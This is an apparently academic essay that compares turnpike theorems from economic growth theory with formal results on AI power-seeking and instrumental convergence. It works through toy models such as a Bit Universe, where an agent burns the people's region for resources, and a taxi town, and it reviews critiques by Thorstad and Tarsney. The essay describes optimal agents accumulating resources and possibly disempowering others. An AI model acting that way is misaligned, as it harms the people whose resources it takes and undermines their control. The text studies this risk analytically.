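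The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. If a cheap lunch in this region would let the agent get more than u from the others, then every optimal strategy takes resources from this region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region. The conclusion still holds if the gain in the other regions is greater than the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

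"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose there are only two regions. People live in the first, which has four 1s and a weight of 0 for the agent. The second has four 0s and a weight of 1. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to change the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four cells in the people's region, it can change all four 0s, for a utility of 4. With enough time, it therefore burns the people's whole region.

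If the agent instead gives each 1 in the people's region a weight of w, the state of that region can make a difference of at most 4w. The third theorem then guarantees that the agent burns something there if 4 is greater than 2 + 4w, that is, if w is below 1/2. The guarantee is exact in this example, because above 1/2 the agent does best to leave the four 1s alone.

Unlike Turner's theorems, which count goals, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results hold for every utility function that meets the conditions, as a turnpike theorem holds for every target in its class. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but "most" reflects their judgement about which conditions hold in the real world. The results are also much weaker than a turnpike theorem, because they guarantee at least one action that produces resources but don't bound the number of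 periods in which the agent does something else.

The model also leaves out the trade-off that makes turnpikes interesting. A planner who converts A into M gives up all of the A for a period without growth, in exchange for faster growth later. This isn't a "cheap lunch", because the conversion doesn't give back the A. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer solar panels as an example of a plan that returns the resources it uses, but panels that take several periods to return the energy used on them don't meet the formal definition either. A version that allowed temporary losses would be closer to both growth theory and their own example.

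Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their theorems mathematically easy and say they will seem trivial to anyone who finds the informal argument obvious. They also acknowledge that real regions aren't independent, that no real agent can find the best possible strategy, and that the model places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Tarsney objects that results with such detailed assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. This objection is fair, though turnpike theorems also rely on detailed assumptions, and economists usually take them as results about particular kinds of economy.

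*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) discusses the model at length, but describes an agent that adds up its utility over all periods, whereas in the original only the final state counts. Thorstad's main objections don't depend on this difference. One is that nobody should be surprised if an agent that cares nothing for people treats them badly, as people treat coffee beans. Another is that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe and could give the people's region a high one, so that the agent would have a reason to move resources there.

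In the example, any weight above 1/2 is enough to protect the four 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in advance that even a high weight doesn't make the agent leave a region alone. If the people's region contained several 0s, the agent would burn them or turn them into 1s until at most one was left, whether or not the people wanted that. This follows from the model, but the further claim that people's preferences would probably go unsatisfied depends on how well the agent's utility function matches those preferences, which the theorems don't address.

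### The conjecture about accumulation

Turner and his co-authors have no theorem about resources. In the discussion section of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they conjecture that an optimal agent with a discount factor close to 1 will usually gain power by gathering resources, and that other agents will be worse off for it. In the 2019 version, they describe a similar statement about Blackwell-optimal agents as a slight extrapolation from their results.

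The example with amounts in the state supports part of this conjecture, but it relies on a deadline. If the planner instead has no deadline, can hold at most 5.55 units, and cares only about long-run average reward, it can reach any amount up to the limit by staying in A. Reaching 5.55 units takes about 36 periods this way, compared with 20 through M, but the delay doesn't affect the long-run average, so the planner has no reason to prefer the faster route.

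Planners still tend to accumulate somewhat, because they start with one unit and 455 of the 556 possible favourite amounts are larger. But a planner whose favourite is 3 units will stop at 3. Until it stops, the only move that permanently removes options is throwing everything away, because a stock of zero cannot grow. In this example, patience gives most planners a reason to avoid losing everything and to acquire the amount they want, but not to acquire as much as possible. Proving a stronger conjecture would require another source of scarcity, such as resources that run out or rivals who take whatever the agent leaves.

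The claim about other agents needs even more support, because the theorems are about a single agent in a fixed environment. Turner and his co-authors write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Thorstad points out that they conjecture such a tendency without arguing for it at length. One possible argument is that an agent keeps more options open by taking resources before others can use them to restrict it. Thorstad counters by citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

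The village example shows how this could happen. Robbing the merchants would give the villagers more tools straight away. But if the merchants never came back, the villagers could no longer trade half of each final harvest for whichever good they wanted. Whether the robbery left them with more options would depend on how much the merchants were carrying, how long the plan was, and whether anyone else would trade with them.

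## Do POWER and the long-run value of resources rank situations alike?

Growth theory compares situations by the long-run value of the agent's stocks. The power-seeking papers compare them by POWER, the normalized optimal value of a state, averaged over reward functions. Each measure is meant to hold for agents with different goals. The two can rank the same states differently because long-run value takes the running reward as fixed, while POWER averages over it.

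### Relative value

In a long problem, the total value of a state mostly reflects the length of the problem. It is more useful to know how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Let g be the best long-run average reward, and suppose it is the same from every starting state. The average-reward optimality equation is

v(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [r(s, a) − g + the average of v over the possible next states].

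The term r(s, a) − g is what an action earns above or below the long-run average, and v(s) is the relative value of state s. Adding the same number to v in every state leaves the equation true, so only differences in v matter.

In the taxi town, where the centre pays 30 an hour and the harbour and suburb pay 20, the average g is 30. Let the relative value v be 0 in the centre. A driver who leaves the suburb at once falls 30 behind the average in the hour spent driving, so v is −30 there. Working an hour in the suburb first would lose another 10. In the harbour, v is also −30.

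To see why the terminal reward drops out, let W_k(s) again be the best total reward with k periods left, so that W_0 is the terminal reward. Suppose that W_k(s) − kg approaches a limit h(s) in every state. As Piunovskiy notes, this happens if no average-optimal rule produces a regular cycle. If we subtract (k + 1)g from both sides of the value-iteration equation for W_(k+1) and let k grow, we get the optimality equation with h in place of v. When the equation has only one solution, up to a constant, h must be v plus some number. That number can depend on the terminal reward, but it is the same in every state, so

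W_k(s) − W_k(s′) approaches v(s) − v(s′)

for every terminal reward.

Suppose the company pays a bonus of 50 for a cab left at the harbour. With one hour left, a driver at the harbour can expect 20 more than a driver in the centre. With three hours left, both can expect the same amount, and with six or more, the driver in the centre can expect 30 more. That difference of 30 is the same if the bonus is for a cab left in the suburb, or if there is no bonus.

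Esteve, Kouhkouh and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic running costs in *The turnpike property and the long-time behavior of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*. Over a long horizon T, the lowest possible cost from state x is close to W(x) + cT + λ. W(x) is the cost of getting to the turnpike from x, c is the cost per unit of time of staying there, and λ is the cost of leaving it at the end to reduce the final cost. Only λ depends on the final cost. The taxi driver's reward from the suburb, with the bonus at the harbour, splits up in the same way into −30 + 30T + 20, where 20 is the bonus minus the hour's pay the driver gives up to collect it.

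Suppose we imitate POWER by drawing the terminal reward at random and averaging the resulting values. If the possible terminal rewards are bounded and the horizon is long, every draw gives almost the same difference in value between two states, and so does the average, whatever the distribution. Averaging therefore can't change the order of two states unless their relative values are equal.

### What a unit of M is worth

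In the three-good economy, where only M grows by 10 per cent per period, if the running reward is the logarithm of growth, then g is ln 1.10. The relative value of M exceeds that of A or B by the same amount, because a conversion loses one period of growth. A unit of M is therefore worth 1.10 units of A or B in the long run. The table shows how many units of A one unit of M is worth to planners with different targets.

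| Periods left | Target A | Target B | Target M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.048 | 1.100 |
| 3 | 1.045 | 1.098 | 1.100 |
| 4 | 1.095 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 5 or more | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

The turnpike proof for this economy set all three prices to 1, but other prices are also valid. If A and B have a price of 1, M can have any price from 1/1.10, or about 0.91, to 1.10 without making any activity profitable. At 1.10, converting A into M breaks even, so the planner loses no value by joining the turnpike. At 0.91, converting M into A breaks even. This price applies to a planner about to leave the turnpike, who must give up 1.10 units of M for each unit of A. Radner's proof works with any price in this range, but a comparison with POWER needs 1.10, the price that matches relative value.

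In the village, no single list of prices measures long-run value. Suppose the villagers start with 8 units of grain and want tools. One more unit of grain at the start would give them about 26 more tools after ten periods, while one tool would give them about 51 more. The tool is worth twice as much because it lets them start farming a period early. If they started with only tools, a unit of grain would be worth twice as much as a tool. Equilibrium prices can't differ by more than a factor of 1.5 here, since they have to hold in every period and the shortage lasts for only one. The value of a good depends on what else the villagers hold, but it still doesn't depend on whether they ultimately want grain or tools.

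### What POWER measures instead

If the state records only which good an agent holds, A, B and M have equal POWER because of the network's symmetry, even though M is worth 10 per cent more to a growing economy.

The two rankings come closer if the state also includes the amount. A planner who must hold A after 20 periods can reach 556 different final amounts from one unit of A and 612 from one unit of M, or 10 per cent more. The 612 include all of the 556, so M is at least as good a start for every utility function. But if the utilities of the amounts are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best available utility averages 0.9982 from A and 0.9984 from M, because a planner with hundreds of options can nearly always find one with a utility close to 1. Both measures rank M above A, but they differ in how much the choice matters.

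Patience affects POWER and relative value differently. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, the difference in their POWER shrinks to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The difference in their relative value doesn't shrink, because relative value is based on totals, while POWER is an average per period.

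For example, suppose three districts lie in a row, and each hour the driver can stay where she is or move to a neighbouring district. She earns the rate of whichever district she is in, and the rates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The middle district has POWER 3/4 at every discount factor, since she can reach any district from it in one step. If she is at one end and the best-paid district is at the other, she has to spend an hour in the middle first. This happens for a third of the reward functions and costs her 3/8 on average when it does, so the average loss over all reward functions is 1/8. POWER multiplies this loss by roughly 1 − γ, so at a discount factor of 0.99 an end district's POWER is only about 0.001 lower than the middle's. Dividing that gap by 1 − γ recovers the 1/8, the average difference in relative value once we leave out the reward for the current state.

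An impatient agent may rank states in a different order. Turner's informal account of the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes two roommates. One chooses today's ice cream shop, and the other chooses where they will live next year. The first has more POWER when the discount factor is near 0, and the second has more when it is near 1.

### More POWER, fewer winners

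An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that an action leading to a state with more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions than an action leading to a state with less. In its example, rewards are independent and uniform, and the discount factor approaches 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal for a third of reward functions. Another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal for the remaining two-thirds.

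A one-way road through the market, the station and the docks, in that order, gives the same numbers. A driver can join it at the market or at the station, and can stay in any district or drive on to the next. She can settle in any of the three districts if she starts at the market, which therefore has POWER 3/4, but in only two if she starts at the station, which has POWER 2/3. But a patient driver should join at the market only if it has the highest reward, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise she would spend an extra hour at the market on her way to the best district.

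The two measures disagree because the gains and losses differ in size. If the market pays best, joining there earns the driver an extra 1/4 per hour, on average, for as long as she works. If it doesn't, she loses 3/8 on average, but only once. POWER is a mean, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, whereas the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal counts each function equally, whatever the size of the gain or loss. Turner et al. describe this as the difference between a mean and a "median".

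Growth planners with long horizons don't face this conflict. The difference in relative value between two stocks is the same for every target, so it equals both the mean and the median across targets, and all the planners agree on which stock is better.

The conflict at the market also disappears if the driver cares only about her long-run average, because a single hour doesn't change that average. Joining at the market is average-optimal for every reward function, and joining at the station for two-thirds of them. Turner and his co-authors point out that the two measures tend to agree at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The road isn't a fork of this kind, because a driver who joins at the market can still reach the station.

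A reader's comment on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* suggests dividing the POWER of a state into contributions from the agent's possible courses, each weighted by how often that course is optimal. The place where the driver chooses between the two entrances has POWER 3/4, of which 1/4 comes from joining at the market and 1/2 from joining at the station. This agrees with the count. To predict which entrance most drivers will use, it is therefore better to divide up the POWER of the place where they choose than to compare the POWER of the places they could go next.

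POWER and relative value are also limited by their assumption that the agent knows the best policy for every reward function. Turner and his co-authors note that there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the policies the agent would actually follow. Under this version, a state with two endings that the agent knows how to reach can rank above a state with three endings, two of which the agent will almost certainly never find.

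### Can any measure of power rank every choice?

Tarsney asks whether a better definition of power would always predict what agents choose. He draws agents' utility functions from a distribution that doesn't favour any final outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, except that agents are almost never indifferent among all outcomes. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

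If one option offers all the lotteries of another plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the added lotteries extend the range in every direction, so that the agent can slightly improve on any lottery in the smaller set, practically every agent prefers the larger set and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney uses these results to support some of the usual claims about instrumental goals. For example, free information never removes a lottery, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But he concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither result applies directly.

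He then proves that no complete ranking of situations is adequate. His example resembles a choice between two raffles with the same ten prizes. In the veto draw, the agent rules out one prize and gets one of the other nine at random. In the ticket draw, one of twelve tickets is drawn at random, with three tickets for a prize of the agent's choice and one for each of the others.

Someone who would be happy with any prize but one should enter the veto draw, which guarantees a good prize, while the ticket draw gives only an 11/12 chance of one. Someone who wants a single prize should enter the ticket draw, where the chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which draw most agents will choose therefore depends on whether most are easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's assumptions don't determine that. He concludes that any notion of power that doesn't refer to how agents get their goals must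 either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict some choices.

POWER ranks every pair of states once someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions. By Tarsney's argument, this completeness has a drawback, and the road through the market is an example of it.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer another situation. In the raffle, this would mean picking a prize, which is at least as good as either draw for everyone. Because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for prediction in a world with many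 powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

### Why growth theory can rank everything, and when it can't

Growth theory can rank situations without giving anyone absolute power, because its planners can exchange what they have for what they want. Suppose the prize is one unit of A, B or M. In the veto draw, a planner strikes out one good and gets either of the others with equal probability. In the ticket draw, three of the five tickets are for a good the planner chooses. If the prize is final, a planner who is equally happy with A or B but has no use for M should choose the veto draw and strike out M. With five or more periods left, the same planner should choose the ticket draw and put three tickets on M, because this gives a 60 per cent chance of the good that is worth most in the long run, compared with 50 per cent in the veto draw. So should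 every other planner who always prefers more of the target.

This agreement assumes that all the planners have the same technology and plenty of time, and that they can all join the same turnpike and leave it for their own targets with limited loss. It also assumes that the best plans do not settle into a cycle that makes the ranking keep depending on the number of periods. In the economy where seeds become seedlings and seedlings become seeds, the optimality equation has a unique solution, in which the two are worth the same. But however long the plan is, a farmer who wants seeds does better to start with seeds if the number of periods is even, and with seedlings if it is odd.

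Relative value can also fail to be unique when there are several turnpikes. Suppose the harbour now pays 30 an hour, the same as the centre. A bonus of 50 at the harbour makes it worth 30 more than the centre, because a driver who starts in the centre loses an hour's pay going to collect it. If the bonus is in the centre, the centre is worth 30 more. A bonus of 10 creates a difference of only 10, because it isn't worth a trip. These differences never fade, and the optimality equation allows any difference between −30 and 30. We could average over bonuses to get one number, but we would have to choose their distribution, and the ranking could depend on that choice, as it does with POWER.

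Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-state example of the same kind. They consider MDPs in which an agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. In these MDPs, relative value isn't unique exactly when some optimal policy has at least two separate sets of states where an agent can remain forever, and travelling between them repeatedly would lower the long-run average reward. They consider this common in practice. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) notes that uniqueness can also fail this way when actions take different lengths of time.

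Having several resting places causes this problem only when their long-run averages are equal. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) studies the more general case in which the best average reward can depend on the starting state. At the taxi driver's fork, for example, a driver already on an island that pays 30 an hour gains 10 an hour on one stuck in a district that pays 20. The gap keeps growing, so there is no finite relative value, but the island ranks higher in a long enough shift because the gap eventually outweighs any bonus.

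Even then, part of the ranking still holds. The harbour and the centre both pay 30, and the suburb still pays 20. A driver in the suburb should go straight to whichever of the other two has the higher relative value, and loses an hour's pay on the way. Since the relative values of the harbour and the centre never differ by more than 30, the suburb is never worth more than either of them in the long run, whatever the bonus.

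## Can turnpike methods extend the power-seeking theorems?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves its most widely applicable result, Theorem 6.13, only for agents that maximize long-run average reward. The paper leaves discount factors just below 1 to future work and doesn't cover finite horizons. Turnpike theory is largely about how results for an unlimited future carry over to a long but limited one, so its methods ought to help with both cases.

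### Discount factors near 1

Little remains to be done for POWER, because it changes continuously with the discount factor, up to and including 1. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at a discount factor of 1 under some distribution of rewards, it also does so at every discount factor close enough to 1. Whether an action is optimal can change abruptly with the discount factor, so optimality needs a different argument.

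David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal at all discount factors close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a short proof of the stronger result that, above some threshold below 1, every policy that is optimal at one discount factor is optimal at all the others. The value of a fixed policy from a fixed state solves a system of linear equations in which the discount factor γ appears as a coefficient, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies and states, some threshold below 1 lies above all these points. Above that threshold, no difference changes sign, so the ranking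 of any two policies from each state is fixed. Any policy that is optimal at a discount factor above the threshold is therefore Blackwell optimal, and average-optimal as well.

Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that some policy stays optimal, and other policies may still tie with it at particular discount factors. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once among three payment schedules. The first pays 1 immediately, the second pays 6 after one period and takes back 8 after two, and the third pays 8/3 after one period and takes back 16/9 after two. The immediate payment is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 up, but the third schedule ties with it at 3/4, so the threshold above which it is the only optimal choice is 3/4.

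This applies to power-seeking theorems because the orbit of any reward function is finite, so the largest of its members' thresholds is below 1. Above that threshold, every policy that is discounted-optimal for a member of the orbit is also average-optimal for that member. If each member also has only one best recurrent state distribution (RSD), its discounted-optimal policies all lead to that RSD, so the number of members that favour each set of RSDs is the same as for average reward.

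Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reaches much the same conclusion in an appendix. Reward functions with several best RSDs have measure zero, so a draw from any continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. Permuting the states doesn't change volumes, so the union of the orbits that contain such a function also has measure zero. Theorem 6.13 therefore holds near 1 for almost all orbits, which largely answers the question that the 2021 paper left open.

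The fork with a hub, where the driver spends an hour on the way to A or B, shows how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. With I and H for the rates on the island and at the hub, and M for the better of A and B, she should cross if

(M − I) + (1 − γ)(H − M) > 0.

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and g the smallest gap between any two rates. The hub can't reverse the order of M and I if 1 − γ is below g/R. For the rates 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, this condition holds when γ is above 14/15, which is the exact threshold for that orbit. If the second-highest rate were 14.99, the threshold would be about 0.9993. No single threshold works for every orbit, but few reward functions require a very high one. With independent uniform rates between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the driver's choice differs from the average-optimal one for at most 2 per cent of reward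 functions.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give an explicit bound on the threshold for MDPs whose rewards and probabilities are rational. It depends on the number of states, the size of the largest reward and a common denominator. Permuting the rewards changes none of these, so the same bound holds across a whole orbit. The bound is extremely conservative. For the five rates above, it guarantees the result only when γ is within about 7 × 10^(−54) of 1.

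Below the threshold, the count for average reward cannot be relied on. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the better of two policies can change at any even number of arbitrarily chosen discount factors.

### Rewards that tie

Suppose every state at the fork has a reward of 1, except the hub, which has 0. Both roads then have a long-run average reward of 1. But the driver loses one hour's reward by crossing the bridge, so the island is strictly better at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

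This orbit has five members, one for each state that could have the 0. The bridge is strictly better if the 0 is on the island, and the roads tie if it is at the fork, A or B. If the 0 is at the fifth state, the island is strictly better with discounting, but the roads tie with average reward. So with discounting, each road is better for one member and they tie for the other three. With average reward, the bridge is better for one member and the roads tie for the other four.

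Adding a second hub on the way to A and B reverses the result. The driver now loses an hour's reward if the 0 is at either hub, so two members of the orbit favour the island and one favours the bridge. Under average reward, one member still favours the bridge and none favours the island, as Theorem 6.13 requires. The theorem's conclusion therefore fails for this orbit at every discount factor below 1.

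The dissertation has a similar example, in which each member of the orbit rewards a single state. Going up is strictly Blackwell optimal for most members, but going down also attains the highest possible average reward for most members.

These exceptions are more common in practice than "almost all orbits" suggests. Someone who programs a game-playing agent may well give it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Such reward functions have measure zero among all reward functions, but people choose them because they are simple.

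### A finite shift

Now suppose there is no discounting and the driver works for T hours, spending the first at the fork. Her rates are between 0 and 1. She also gets a terminal reward that depends on her final district, and no two terminal rewards differ by more than w.

After the first hour, the island pays (T − 1)I and the bridge pays H + (T − 2)M, plus the terminal reward in each case. Crossing therefore gains

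(T − 1)(M − I) + (H − M) + (the difference in terminal rewards).

The hub can cost her at most 1 and the terminal rewards at most w. If M is higher than I, she should cross whenever (T − 1)(M − I) exceeds 1 + w. If I is higher than M, the same calculation with the signs reversed shows when she should go to the island. The better final district therefore decides her first move once

T − 1 > (1 + w)/gap,

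where the gap is the difference between I and M.

For example, with w = 5 and a shift of 1,001 hours, a gap above 0.006 is enough. If the rates are independent and uniform, the probability that I is within 0.006 of M is at most 1.2 per cent. The driver crosses the bridge for between 66.1 and 67.3 per cent of reward functions, compared with 66.7 per cent under average reward. This is true even if someone who knows all the rates chooses the terminal rewards to keep her on the island.

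The same reasoning works for a count over an orbit. With the rates 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, going through the hub can reduce the total reward by at most 15, and the smallest gap is 1. If terminal rewards differ by at most 50, then in any shift of 67 hours or more, the bridge is better under 80 of the 120 assignments and the island is better under the other 40. More generally, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and every route leads within k periods to a state that the agent can't leave, an optimal policy ends in the best of these states once (T − k) × gap exceeds k + w.

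The limit on terminal rewards is essential. If the company pays a bonus of T for finishing on the island, the driver gets at least T there and at most T − 1 across the bridge, so she should go to the island under every reward function. A smaller bonus of c for each hour of the shift leaves the bridge with a share of

2/3 − c + c³/3

of reward functions when the shift is long. At c = 0.1 this is 57 per cent, and above about 0.17 it is less than half. Such a bonus is really a running reward that the company pays late, so it doesn't fade into the background as the shift gets longer.

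### Forks with no way back

The fork is simple enough to solve directly. For a general theorem, it would be convenient to reuse an existing turnpike proof, but most of these assume that an agent can reach and leave the turnpike with limited loss of reward. Piunovskiy's undiscounted theorem requires the value of an extra period to become the same in every state as the horizon grows. The fork doesn't meet this condition, because an extra hour is worth I to a driver on the island and A to a driver at A, however long the shift.

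Much of what the power-seeking theorems show depends on forks like this one, where two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs. Turner et al. suggest that such forks are reasonably common when actions are irreversible.

Suppose a ferry makes moves reversible by connecting the island, A and B, and each trip takes an hour. An agent that maximizes average reward can now start in either direction under every reward function, because it can take the ferry to the best district later. In every orbit, each first move is therefore optimal for the same number of reward functions. But a turnpike theorem does apply. If one district pays more than the other two, then with enough time left the driver should go there, whatever the terminal rewards are. A wrong first move costs her at most two hours' pay, whereas without the ferry she would lose some pay in every remaining hour.

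Schweitzer and Federgruen studied the case without the ferry in 1977. Their MDPs can have several separate groups of states where an agent can settle, and the best long-run average reward, g*(s), can depend on the starting state s. Let W_n(s) again be the best total reward from s with n periods left. They show that W_n(s) − n·g*(s) stays bounded as n grows, a result they trace to an earlier paper by Brown. They also use the fact that, for any terminal reward, value iteration eventually stops using actions that lower the best attainable average.

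The bound explains why. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, terminal rewards are between 0 and w, and without a terminal reward W_n(s) is always within C of n·g*(s). If an action lowers the best attainable average by some gap, then with n periods left after it, the agent can expect at most

1 + n(g*(s) − gap) + C + w.

The best action yields at least (n + 1)g*(s) − C. Therefore, once n × gap exceeds 2C + w + 1, the agent should avoid the action that lowers the average.

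This generalizes the calculation at the fork to allow for chance and loops. An orbit has finitely many members, so one can use the largest C and the smallest gap among them. If the two roads lead to separate sets of RSDs and each member has a single best RSD, Schweitzer and Federgruen's results show that beyond some horizon the count of first moves is the same as for average reward. The permutation argument determines which road gets more members of the orbit.

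They also characterize what an agent must do to be average-optimal. It must never take an action that lowers g*, and in the states it keeps returning to, its actions must also satisfy the optimality equation with g*(s) as the average. The condition on g* governs the choice at an irreversible fork, where power-seeking theorems are most useful, while the optimality equation governs behaviour after the agent has settled, which is closer to the usual subject of turnpike theory.

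An agent can meet the requirement about g* without meeting the other requirement. For example, a driver who stays at a crossroads forever never loses access to the best district, but never earns its rate. According to Schweitzer and Federgruen, long finite plans avoid this kind of problem when W_n(s) − n·g*(s) approaches a limit, because the rules that are best with many periods left are then average-optimal. Without a limit, those rules may not be average-optimal.

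The limit of W_n(s) − n·g*(s) exists for every terminal reward exactly when some average-optimal policy has no fixed cycle and keeps returning to every state to which any average-optimal policy keeps returning. This policy may have to choose actions at random. In one of Schweitzer and Federgruen's examples, three states form a ring. An agent that always moves in the same direction returns to its starting point every three periods. An agent that tosses a coin each period to choose its direction can return after either two periods or three, so it has no fixed cycle. When no suitable policy exists, W_n(s) − n·g*(s) eventually repeats in a cycle, and Schweitzer and Federgruen show how to calculate its length.

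### Agents that fall short of the optimum

The value-loss argument gives a useful result even for agents that make mistakes. Let C be the fixed cost of the comparison path, meaning the most by which its total can fall short of a plan with no losses at all. Suppose each period off the turnpike loses at least d. The best plan is at least as good as the comparison path, so a plan within η of the best falls short of the lossless total by at most C + η. If it spends τ periods off the turnpike, then

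τ ≤ (C + η)/d.

In the three-good economy, where M grows by 10 per cent per period and A and B grow by 5, we measure losses in logarithms. The comparison path makes two conversions, for a total loss of 2 ln 1.10, or about 0.191. Each period in A or B adds a loss of ln(1.10/1.05), or about 0.0465. The best plan can therefore spend at most four periods with no stock in M. A planner who ends with at least 90 per cent of the best possible amount has an η of about 0.105 and can spend at most six such periods. One who ends with only half has an η of about 0.693 and can spend at most 18, so a plan of 1,000 periods still keeps some stock in M for at least 982 of them.

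The bounds of six and 18 are exact for plans of those lengths, because a planner who wants A can stay in A throughout and still end with the required share. In much longer plans, the same planner can spend at most four and 16 periods off M, respectively.

Here η is a total for the whole plan, so it grows with the horizon if the agent loses something in every period. If the agent's log growth falls short by an average of 0.005 per period, it can spend up to about 11 per cent of a long plan off M.

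A permutation argument gives no such budget, because it determines which option is better but not by how much. If we divide every reward by 1,000, each member of an orbit still favours the same option, but an agent that tolerates a loss of η may now find every option acceptable. No positive η therefore works for all orbits. The argument also compares whole options without adding up losses across periods, so it can't limit the number of periods in which an agent does something else.

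Turner's dissertation extends the power-seeking theorems to agents whose average loss per period is at most ε. If one action is optimal strictly more often than another under a given distribution of rewards, the inequality still holds for some positive ε. But Turner notes that ε may be extremely small, and that the results "do not seem very practically interesting". If ε is as large as the range of rewards, every policy is near-optimal. The results also concern only whether some near-optimal policy takes the action, so an agent with several near-optimal policies may choose among them by a rule that usually avoids power.

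POWER is easier to handle. If an agent is within ε of optimal under every reward function, its average loss is also at most ε. So if two states differ in POWER by more than ε, their ranking stays the same, even if the agent loses the full ε in the state with more POWER and nothing in the other.

Suppose that, at the fork with uniform rates, a driver who cares about her long-run average accepts any road that earns her at most 0.1 per hour less than the best one. She must cross the bridge for about 57 per cent of reward functions, must go to the island for about 24 per cent, and can do either for the other 19 per cent. If she goes to the island whenever it is acceptable, she crosses the bridge for fewer than half of reward functions once she tolerates a loss of more than about 0.17 per hour. This is the same figure as for the bonus that grew with the shift, because giving up 0.17 an hour to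 be on the island has the same effect on her choice as being paid 0.17 an hour to go there.

A fixed total tolerance matters less and less in a long shift. If the driver accepts any plan within η of the best, the condition for her first move becomes

(T − 1) × gap > 1 + w + η.

With w = 5, η = 10 and 1,001 hours, at most 3.2 per cent of reward functions fail it. This extends the power-seeking result to imperfect agents, but it needs a distribution that makes small gaps rare, which counting permutations doesn't provide. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable decision-makers doesn't assume optimality, but it gives a count of parameters instead of a limit on losses.

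### Cycles and discounted losses

In Piunovskiy's random walk, the best move depends on whether the distance is odd or even. The best choice at a fork can depend on parity in the same way. Suppose a driver can take the left road to district P or the right road to district Q, and must then alternate between the two districts every hour. Her rates are between 0 and 1, and she gets a bonus of 2 if she spends the last hour of her shift at P.

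In a three-hour shift, counting the first hour at the fork, the left road takes the driver to P and then Q, and the right road takes her to Q and then P. Both roads give the same running reward, but only the right one ends at P. The same is true of any longer shift with an odd number of hours. With an even number of hours, only the left road ends at P, and the difference between the two rates is too small to outweigh the bonus. The driver should therefore take the right road in every odd shift of three hours or more and the left road in every even one. This holds for every reward function in every orbit, so each extra hour switches the optimal road for all of them.

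Both roads lead to the same RSD, half the time at P and half at Q, so they have the same average reward. With no last hour and a discount factor below 1, the driver should enter at the district that pays more. The extensions to long finite horizons and to discount factors near 1 therefore give different answers, even though each member of the orbit has a single best RSD. To determine the first move, a theorem has to either assume that different first moves lead to different long-run averages, or rule out cycles like this one and deal separately with what happens before the agent settles.

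The other difficulty is discounting, which can make the turnpike's later benefits too small to justify the losses a growth planner would take to reach it. Similarly, a one-time loss of reward at a fork can keep a discounting agent from choosing the larger set of options.

Suppose the bridge leads through five districts in a row, and the driver spends an hour in each before reaching A or B. Together with the fork, the island, A and B, this makes nine states. One has a reward of −100, and the other eight have different rewards between 0 and 1. Under average reward, the bridge is optimal for two-thirds of the orbit. At a discount factor of 0.98, the positive rewards after the fork add at most 49 to the driver's discounted return. If the −100 is in one of the five districts, passing through it reduces her discounted return by at least 90, so she should go to the island. The −100 is in a district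 for five-ninths of the orbit, so the island is optimal for a majority.

A discount factor close enough to 1 restores the majority for the bridge, but it may have to be very close. If the reward in the best district over the bridge is only 0.01 higher than on the island, the driver should accept the loss of 100 on the way only if the discount factor is above about 0.9999.

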